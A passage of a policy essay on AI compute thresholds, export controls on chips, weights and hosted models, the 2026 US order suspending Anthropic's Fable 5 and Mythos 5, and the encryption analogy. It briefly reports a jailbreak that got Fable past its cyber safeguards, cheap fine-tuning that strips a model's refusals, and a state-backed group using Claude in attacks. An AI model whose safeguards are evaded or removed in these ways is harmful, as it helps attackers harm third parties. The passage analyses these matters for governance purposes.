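On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published figures that made this problem much more immediate. According to Kaplan, most of that year's Claude releases, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, counting post-training. Many used "considerably less" (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post).

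In October 2025 Kilpatrick Townsend cited an Epoch AI projection that about ten models would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations by 2026, and that the number would grow rapidly after that. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high.

SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic despite the disclosure. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the compute threshold, and another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the disclosure doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models exceeded it. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic would still have to publish its safety framework.

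SB 53 excludes models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, even when a covered company makes them. Anthropic could therefore release a powerful Claude model without the report that the law requires for a frontier model. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, covers a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules.

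The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, so it still covers any Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has recommended the same threshold for large American developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do. By the erosion formula, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need less than 10^25 FLOP in seven months to two years.

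Sacks argued on 30 November that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was far too low. He put leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, and said the threshold would burden small developers and so help the best-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's figures showed that some frontier models had used less than a tenth of the compute he estimated.

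His concern about small companies is stronger, because a well-funded start-up can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $17 million to $48 million on H100s at late-2026 prices. A revenue test like California's would protect most start-ups without raising the compute threshold, but it would also exempt a dangerous model from a company with little revenue.

### Is compute still a useful filter?

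Supporters of thresholds rarely claim that compute measures danger accurately. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and should base stricter requirements on the results of that examination.

Training compute is a convenient threshold. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they know before training starts whether they will exceed the threshold. A regulator can apply the rule with one multiplication, and nearly all AI developers can see immediately that it doesn't affect them. Capability tests take much longer and require a model that already exists.

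Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models of 2024 often beat much larger ones from about a year earlier. Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, or give it more compute when it answers, and a count of training operations captures little of this. She concluded that the thresholds then in use were likely to fail.

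Heim and Koessler's argument is a partial answer to her. A filter doesn't need to rank models by danger, as long as the dangerous ones are above the threshold. But Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of the most capable models are now below California's threshold, and a filter that misses those models fails at its purpose, even if it costs little to use.

Hooker also recommended thresholds that change over time and combine compute with other measures of risk. European law allows both, since the Commission can change the threshold and designate individual models. McCandlish wants regulators to also consider a model's actual abilities and how fast AI is speeding up research.

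People disagree about whether to raise or lower the compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 because the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. Anthropic wants American lawmakers to lower theirs to 10^25.

Legislators could reasonably raise a training-compute threshold over time or lower it, but they have to choose, because raising it keeps the law limited to the leading developers and lowering it keeps today's abilities covered. If a threshold starts at 10^26 operations, frontier training compute quadruples each year, and the compute needed for a fixed ability falls sixfold each year, the threshold would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^27 in two years to cover only the leading developers. To cover today's abilities, it would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24, which is nearly 600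 times lower than the raised threshold.

Regulators also rely on companies to report their own compute. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the US can independently check these reports, or detect a developer who avoids the threshold by splitting up a run or using distillation. A 2023 order by President Biden, since revoked, required both cloud companies and developers to report, and Ansari thinks it showed that such reporting can work. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Those records could reveal a large unreported run, but not one on a company's own hardware or one divided among several providers.

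These gaps matter much more for a ban than for a duty to report. Barnett considers an international agreement that would prohibit training above a set level of compute and require states to monitor large clusters of chips. Better algorithms would force states to keep lowering both the limit and the size of the clusters they monitor. If a single consumer GPU could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, the system would become unworkable. Barnett therefore thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably also require limits on AI research.

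On LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements of this kind, because they suggest that smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be dangerous. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, or about 70 million hours on an H100. Someone with a thousand H100s would need nearly eight years, so a monitor would have plenty of time to notice. But with efficiency improving sixfold a year, the same job would take about 16 months if it began one year later, and under three months if it began two years later.

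## Export controls on AI chips, weights and hosted models

An export control can keep a foreign developer from training a large model, whereas a compute threshold only imposes duties on those who train one. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. In January 2025 it issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the largest closed models, but never enforced it. In June 2026 it blocked foreigners from using two models hosted by Anthropic, then lifted the order 18 days later.

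### Chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chip exports. It sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, according to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the 2025 rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

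Export controls suit chips much better than software because the controls rely on scarcity. Nobody can download a copy of a chip, and very few companies can make the best ones.

BIS strengthened the 2022 controls in October 2023. Since November 2023, it has also required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS repeated this requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026 because its decision not to enforce the 2025 rule had left doubt about which older requirements still applied.

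Some chips reach China despite export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes smuggling as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets, but does not estimate how many chips get through. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act that would require companies to verify where their chips are.

Chatham House, a British think tank, expects chip controls to largely fail to slow Chinese AI, even with better enforcement, because developers can make up for missing chips with more efficient methods. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model for far less money than its American competitors spent. But DeepSeek might still have gained from more chips. American companies can use efficient methods too, and have more chips to use them on. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit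 Chinese companies' computing power, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train V4 on Huawei chips suggests the same. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by an unknown amount, but clearly have not stopped them from building good models.

The US government has also chosen to make chips less scarce. In early 2026 BIS began to consider licences for sending Nvidia's H200 to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, which include limiting the total computing power of the exported chips to half that of the chips shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS also requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment and the buyer to screen remote users.

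### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company needed a licence to buy H100s for its own data centre in Singapore, but until November 2026 it could get around the restrictions by paying a local company for time on H100s already there.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule, which took effect on 19 November, controls the supply of chips rather than banning their rental. Anyone shipping advanced chips to any country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

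The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that will need newer chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

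BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS itself, had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

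The 12 million TPP limit is well above what cheap post-training needs. The table shows what 750 H100s can do at 40 percent of their maximum speed, except for the Olmo 3 row, which uses the GPU-hours the Allen Institute reported.

| Job | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens | 14 seconds, in theory |
| Repeat the final training of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 | 11 weeks |
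| Train a model with 10^25 FLOP | 13 months |
| Train a model with 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years |

The same 750 GPUs could run about 40 copies of Kimi K3, compressed to 4 bits per weight. So the rule doesn't prevent Chinese companies from fine-tuning or running existing models abroad, but it makes renting enough chips to train a frontier model much harder. A company might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. That would suit many small jobs better than one large training run, which needs fast connections between its chips.

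A lower limit would not have stopped fine-tuning either, because it takes only a few GPUs, which a buyer can find almost anywhere. It would mostly have added paperwork for data centres with small Chinese customers.

### The Diffusion Rule and model weights

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, a week before leaving office. It extended chip licensing to the whole world. BIS would normally approve chips for 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse them for China. Most other countries could each receive 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 49,000 H100s, before BIS started refusing licences.

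The rule also created the first US export control on AI models. A new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, would require a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations, including post-training. BIS would presume approval for companies from the 18 partners and refusal for almost everyone else. The control also covered models trained outside the United States on chips subject to US export controls.

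This control relied on secrecy, so the rule included detailed security requirements. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies from partner countries could keep controlled weights in some other countries without a licence if they protected the data centre well enough. They had to store the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave. Any connection that could carry the weights out within six months had to go through a narrow interface that the company had reviewed and secured. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection running at only 127 kilobytes a second could carry out in six months. That is about 1 percent of the speed of a 100-megabit home connection.

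### Why published weights were exempt

These controls did not apply to published weights, because US export regulations generally do not cover published technology. The security requirements also specified that nothing in them should "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company could therefore publish its best model's weights without a licence, but would have needed one to send the same weights privately to a customer in India.

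The exemption also affected closed models. The rule did not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used tests. If *N* is that number of operations, then

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and *N*

Suppose that matching the best published model takes 3 × 10^26 operations. A company could then export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without a licence. As open-weight models improved, the control could stop covering abilities that anyone could already download, without BIS having to write a new rule.

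The rule was weak because it compared the operations used to train the two models rather than their abilities. In the same example, a closed model trained inefficiently with 4 × 10^26 operations would still need a licence, even if it was worse than the published model. The best model in the world would need no licence if it was trained efficiently enough to use only 8 × 10^25. The second case now looks realistic, since Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations.

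Fine-tuned versions of published models were exempt too, up to a very high limit. ArentFox Schiff explains that a model derived from open weights came under control only if its additional training used more than

the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 25% of *M* operations

where *M* is the number of operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The 25 percent test therefore matters only when *M* is above 10^26.

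Even reaching the lower limit would cost about $41 million to $119 million on H100s at late-2026 prices, so someone could spend $30 million improving an open-weight model, keep the new weights secret and sell them abroad without a licence. The rule was stricter about controlled models made abroad. These remained controlled after fine-tuning or compression, so making small changes to a stolen copy did not remove the licence requirement.

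*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption for published weights for leaving most open-source AI development outside the controls. That is correct, and the exemption did weaken the rule, but covering published weights would have required the government to forbid American companies from publishing them. Even then, foreign companies could have published their own, and a licence requirement could not have recalled copies already in circulation.

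The rule was never tested. Companies and allied governments objected to it, and on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule on data centres removed most of it, including the entry for model weights.

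### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two technically similar models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. It offered Mythos only to trusted partners and Fable to the public, with safeguards that restricted help with sensitive topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic had warned that Fable could do serious damage without its safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

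At 5:21pm that Friday, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no quick way to tell which users were American. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

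The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. According to the company, someone had asked the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Fable found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

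In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey connect the order to a more serious ability, pointing out that an earlier preview of Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Both accounts could be right, because a minor jailbreak might worry officials a lot if they thought it could lead to the full abilities of Mythos. But the evidence Anthropic describes doesn't show that anyone had got that far, and the government published no evidence of its own.

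Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others, and none of the testers had found a jailbreak that worked across a broad range of cyber tasks. Anthropic argued that every model has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model because of one would stop nearly all new releases. The company had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the experiments on removing safeguards also suggest that no developer could meet a demand for perfect safeguards.

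Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. This may be why a Moonshot employee later gave 1 July as Fable's release date.

The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter explaining the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models.

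The published terms don't mention foreign users, although the order concerned only them. The government had used export controls to gain a say in how Anthropic releases its models, much as licensing once gave the NSA influence over the design of encryption products. It gained similar influence over OpenAI without issuing an order. OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners instead of fully launching it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

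### Why the order was legally new

Chow describes the June order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. The order restricted the use of a service whose weights never left Anthropic's control, whereas the Diffusion Rule restricted the transfer of weights. The Diffusion Rule also favoured partner countries and exempted permanent employees of companies based there or in the United States, but the order made no exception for those countries or employees.

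US export law already had some basis for such an order. Giving controlled technical information to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the same law covers chatbot answers that contain controlled information, and that the company hosting the model is probably the exporter. A company may be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

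In tests described in the article, the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers about several categories of military equipment. Without any jailbreak, every model produced information that probably needed an export licence in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

Screening each answer would be very difficult. Experts can take hours to decide whether technical information is export-controlled, and the need for a licence also depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. A reply to a Canadian in Canada might need no licence, while the same reply to a South African in the United States might need one. The June order avoided judging each answer by blocking foreigners from using the models at all, but Anthropic then had to identify which users were foreigners, which it couldn't do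 in one evening.

A hosting company could prepare for another such order by checking customers' nationality in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider such checks. They would let Americans keep their access during a future suspension, but would not stop an American from misusing a jailbreak or a foreigner from borrowing an American's account.

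No general rule for hosted models has followed. The changes Morrison Foerster lists for November 2026 cover chips, chip factories and data centres, and remove the old control on weights. A developer therefore still has no published standard for judging whether its next model might prompt the same kind of letter.

### Allies lose access too

The order cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski say these users had no contractual remedy. British users lost access to a model whose safeguards their government had helped test. Chatham House had warned in April that middle powers should be careful about relying on AI systems they didn't control, because US policy had become unpredictable.

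Woodward and Rogoyski don't think most countries can afford to train their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The two recommend that countries unable to train frontier models negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers within their borders and keep open-weight models as a backup.

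Their suggested backup became more practical within weeks, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. A government can rent or buy enough GPUs to run K3, fine-tune it cheaply for its own needs, and keep using it whatever the US government decides. But American officials accuse Moonshot, a Chinese company, of distilling Claude, so Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on such models also carries political risk. K3 was also much weaker than the best closed models in the British and American cyber tests, so it would not fully replace Mythos for finding vulnerabilities.

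The June order therefore gave allies a reason to adopt the models that the United States has least power over. The eighteen-day suspension was too short to change many governments' plans, but repeated suspensions could change more of them.

### Controls when the weights are public

Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours because every copy ran on computers it controlled or could cut off. Nobody could do that to K3 after Moonshot published its weights.

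Control of hosted models is therefore useful only for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. In the summer of 2026 those still included the most advanced cyberattacks. Suspending a model also stops its distillation during the suspension, since nobody can collect new answers from it. But an order to suspend a model only slightly better than K3 would achieve very little, and it would still cut off every legitimate foreign customer.

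The Diffusion Rule would not have stopped K3 either. If Moonshot had trained K3 with more than 10^26 operations on American-controlled chips, the rule might have covered its weights at first, but the control would have ended when Moonshot published them. A control on closed weights can still prevent a developer from selling or sending its best model to a hostile government. That matters more now that anyone who gets the weights can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for a few hundred dollars. But keeping the weights out of such hands depends mostly on good security, because licence requirements don't stop theft.

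Of these measures, only chip controls can affect how soon Moonshot or DeepSeek produces a stronger open-weight model. They can make K3's successor take longer to train and make either model harder to serve to millions of people, but they can't undo K3's release or make it expensive to fine-tune. The value of the delay depends partly on whether defenders use it to do things like fix the software flaws that the best closed models can already find.

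## How far the cryptography comparison holds

People who expect controls on AI to fail often point to the US encryption controls. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Encryption programs and AI models are both software, which anyone can copy.
2. Strong encryption became cheap to produce, and this defeated the controls on it.
3. Post-training an AI model is becoming cheap.
4. Therefore, controls on AI capabilities will also fail.

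The usual lesson of the 1990s, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, is that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy and share for almost nothing. They think open-weight models raise the same problem in a new form. *The Open-Weight Paradox* finds that export controls work reasonably well on physical material that officials can trace and much less well on software, and that published weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium.

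Neither paper goes as far as the conclusion above. Woodward and Rogoyski expect restrictions to fail slowly, and say that a country locked out of the best models for months or years would suffer real harm in the meantime. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that governments move their controls to chips, which would be pointless if every control on AI had to fail.

In *H200*, Lewis also applies the lesson to chips. Lewis lists US export controls that led other countries to build their own satellites and drones, and says American software companies were losing ground to foreign ones until the government relaxed the encryption rules. The list is a useful warning, but Lewis chose it to show failures and mentions only one success, jet-engine designs. Lewis also gives no sales figures for encryption, and American companies still made over half of the world's information technology sales while the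 rules were in force.

### What became cheap in each case

A developer can keep a closed model's weights secret, though anyone can copy them once they are published. The US government could not hold back encryption this way because the methods were already public. Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime* recounts how a computing journal published the RSA method in the 1970s. A single programmer could write a working program from the published description, but nobody can write down a model's weights from a description of the model. MIT Press could print PGP as a book, while Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 2.8 billion pages at 1,000 weights per page.

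Cheap encryption was only partly responsible for defeating the controls. PGP had been free for most of a decade when pressure from companies, Congress and the courts made the government relax them.

Post-training has become cheap, apart from the reinforcement learning behind the best reasoning. This doesn't show that AI controls will fail as encryption controls did, because different things became cheap. A programmer who wrote an encryption program produced the whole capability, whereas someone who fine-tunes K3 changes a capability that Moonshot paid to produce.

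| | Writing strong encryption in the 1990s | Changing a published model | Building a new frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes | A published method, a programmer and a personal computer | Downloaded weights and a few GPUs | Up to about 100,000 GPUs and a research team |
| Cost | The programmer's time | Under $500 to remove Kimi K2.5's refusals | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| What a government can withhold | Very little | Very little | Advanced chips |

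Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-GPU cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, and expect the largest single training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. But they estimate that matching a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million in 2026. So the encryption argument eventually applies to pretraining, but only to abilities that the leading companies have already surpassed.

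### When an old version is good enough

Encryption reached a level that was good enough. If the longest key that a new personal computer can find within a month by trying every possibility grows by one bit every 16 months, starting from Diffie and Landau's estimate for 1992, it won't reach 128 bits until about 2109. People who got strong encryption in the 1990s didn't need a stronger version later, so a single failure of a control was permanent.

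In computer security, an AI model does not stay good enough for long. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in which the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months earlier. An attacker with last year's model may face defenders who have used this year's model to fix their software, so a government that fails to control one model can still gain something by delaying the next.

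This applies only where defenders can keep up. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen would stay dangerous however good later models became, because a software update can't fix a new disease. A single failure to control such an ability would be as permanent as it was for encryption. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that countries agree never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. They warn that once such weights were public, terrorists would have permanent access to them.

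An older model can be good enough for some defensive work too. Woodward and Rogoyski say that sorting security logs and reviewing code often don't need the best model available. But they don't expect an older model to put defenders on equal terms with an attacker who has a newer one.

### Who is at risk when a control fails

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a crime but not carry one out, whereas some AI abilities directly threaten other people. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which, it says, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that this account comes from Anthropic alone and that nobody has independently verified how far the attacks succeeded.

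The greater danger to others is a reason to try harder to control AI, but it doesn't make a control more likely to work. The danger also raises the standard a control has to meet. The NSA could tolerate a few copies of PGP abroad because it worried about mass use. A control on help with biological weapons has to stop a small number of people willing to go to some trouble, and the encryption controls were least effective against people like that.

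AI also protects its users in some fields, and there the old case for wide access is still strong. In July 2026 Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others issued a joint statement, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. EFF had similarly complained that the June order against Anthropic's models took away a tool security teams could use to find and fix flaws. It is much harder to see how ordinary people could use a model that can design pathogens to protect themselves.

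### Chips as the new uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues think comparing AI with ordinary software understates the danger. They compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Few companies can make the chips, and inspectors can count how many exist. They also argue that computing power largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the power of a bomb. Encryption ran on any computer, so it needed no such scarce ingredient.

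This is the best reason to expect AI controls to do better than the encryption controls did. But unlike the amount of uranium in a bomb, the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three or more every year. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between compute and scores on standard tests. Even so, some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, so compute can be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better.

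Unlike a finished bomb, a finished model can also be copied. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to stop terrorists and small hostile states, which would struggle to obtain thousands of chips. Chip controls may well keep such groups from pretraining a model, but a group that can download K3 doesn't need to pretrain one. That is why Hendrycks and colleagues also want to restrict the publication of weights.

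Smugglers get around chip controls as well. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, before US authorities shut it down. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which could train a 10^25 FLOP model in about eight weeks if they all reached one data centre. Chips are still easier to control than software, because smugglers have to move each one, whereas a single leaked copy of a program can be duplicated worldwide.

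The United States also controlled hardware in the 1990s, by restricting exports of computers and chips above a set speed. Lewis explains that chips improved so quickly that officials had to keep updating the limit, and that buyers could get around it by combining several slower chips. The speed limit became outdated much as the 40-bit key limit did, and compute thresholds for AI are becoming outdated now. Combining weaker chips is less practical for training a frontier model, because the chips need very fast connections between them.

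Lewis also argues that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry, which now ranks third in the world. But that ranking covers all chips, and DeepSeek's failure to train V4 on Huawei's chips suggests that China still has trouble replacing the most advanced ones. CoCom left the Soviet Union short of computers. The record on hardware is mixed, but more encouraging for governments than the record on software.

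### Foreign suppliers and business pressure

The cryptography comparison holds best once a model is public. Nobody can recall published weights, and foreign companies keep publishing more. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place". It notes that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code in the week of the June order, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed within days. It also accepts that a control can still buy time, and that neither release proved open models had caught up with Mythos.

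Fewer countries supply AI models than once supplied encryption. In 1999 researchers found encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States or China. They warn that China could restrict its companies' future models, for example if someone used one of their models to attack Chinese interests. Existing copies would keep working, but the restriction would cut off most of the supply of new models from outside the United States, which no government could have done with encryption.

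Woodward and Rogoyski also compare hosted models to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, partly because they did not want to depend on American promises. GPS is a closer match for a hosted model than encryption is. Nobody could copy GPS, just as nobody outside can copy a closed model without its weights, but other countries could pay to replace it. Replacing it took a long time, and Europe's Galileo system did not begin service until 2016.

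Business pressure has returned too. When reports spread in July 2026 that the US government might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It asked for safeguards based on what a model can do and who uses it, rather than limits on publication. Microsoft and the others issued their joint statement two days later.

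In the 1990s the American software industry mostly opposed the encryption controls, but AI companies disagree about restricting open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the leading developers of closed models did not sign the statement as first published, and that two of them were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week. Each side has money at stake, because free models compete with closed ones and NVIDIA sells chips to people who run either kind. A government that wants to restrict open weights therefore has allies that it lacked in the fight over encryption.

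### Would the courts treat weights as speech?

Bernstein's lawsuit added to the pressure on the encryption controls because judges accepted that his source code was speech. If model weights were speech too, the US government would find it much harder to require a licence before anyone published them. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the export rules' exemption for widely available software reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

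The appeals judges in Bernstein's case reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. They took no position on object code, which normally only machines read.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that distributing weights is generally conduct rather than speech. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert can't learn much from billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it with a computer. Weights mainly function as instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as when a law in practice stops people from using models at all, or when someone publishes weights to protest against regulation. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that sharing weights is conduct.

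Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that weights are data, not instructions. Developers choose the text a language model learns from, and the weights hold a compressed representation of it. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment can protect a company's choices in compiling other people's speech, even when software applies them. Paradis sees no reason to treat the choice of training text differently. In this view, it doesn't matter that people can't read the weights, because they can't read the raw numbers in a digital photograph either. If Paradis is right, the government would have to show that a law restricting language models served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn.

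*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) extends the argument to post-training and counts a developer's choice of alignment objectives and guardrails as protected editorial control. By that reasoning, someone who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing requests might also claim to be making an editorial choice.

One weakness of the comparison with a photograph is that opening an image file shows the picture the photographer chose, whereas running a model produces new text that its developer never saw. Paradis recognises that models transform their data far more than ordinary compression does, but sees no reason in existing law why this should matter.

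A more recent ruling supports Rozenshtein's side. New Jersey made it a crime to give computer files for 3D-printed guns to people without a manufacturer's licence, and the company Defense Distributed sued. Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Judges must consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code expresses. The court dismissed the suit because the company had not explained enough about its files to apply this test.

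Most releases of model weights would probably do badly on the same test, since people download weights to run them. A researcher who publishes a small model so that colleagues can study how it works would have a stronger claim.

Krause also reviewed two older appeals rulings that, unlike Bernstein's, were never withdrawn. In 2000 a court held that encryption source code was protected as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001 another court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did. So even if a court ruled that weights are speech, the government might still be able to regulate them.

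Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the Court had not said by early December whether it would hear the case.

EFF, which supported Bernstein's suit, still thinks restricting access to AI models raises the same speech concerns as restricting encryption did, but it accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation. The reasoning in Bernstein v. United States protects research papers and training code well, but protects model weights much less.

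A ruling against weights would not stop Moonshot from publishing its models. If the US government tried to block downloads, Americans could invoke a separate right that Barthold emphasises, the right to receive information whatever its source.

### The claim that survives

A LessWrong post that is also called *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that export controls focus on creating models, even though most capability spreads through fine-tuning and use. It compares this to guarding a factory after someone has posted the blueprints online. Published weights are more like the factory's product than its blueprints. They let people use and alter K3 but don't give them the means to build its successor.

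The comparison with cryptography fits the post-training of released models much better than the pretraining of new ones. Refusals in a released model are like the 40-bit limit in Netscape's free browser, but easier to remove. Many people will keep the version they are given, but anyone who wants an unrestricted one can make or find it.

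## Controls that do not depend on expensive training

Cheap post-training leaves some controls intact. The company that hosts a closed model can still decide who uses it, because customers don't have the weights they would need to alter.

### Who may use a closed model

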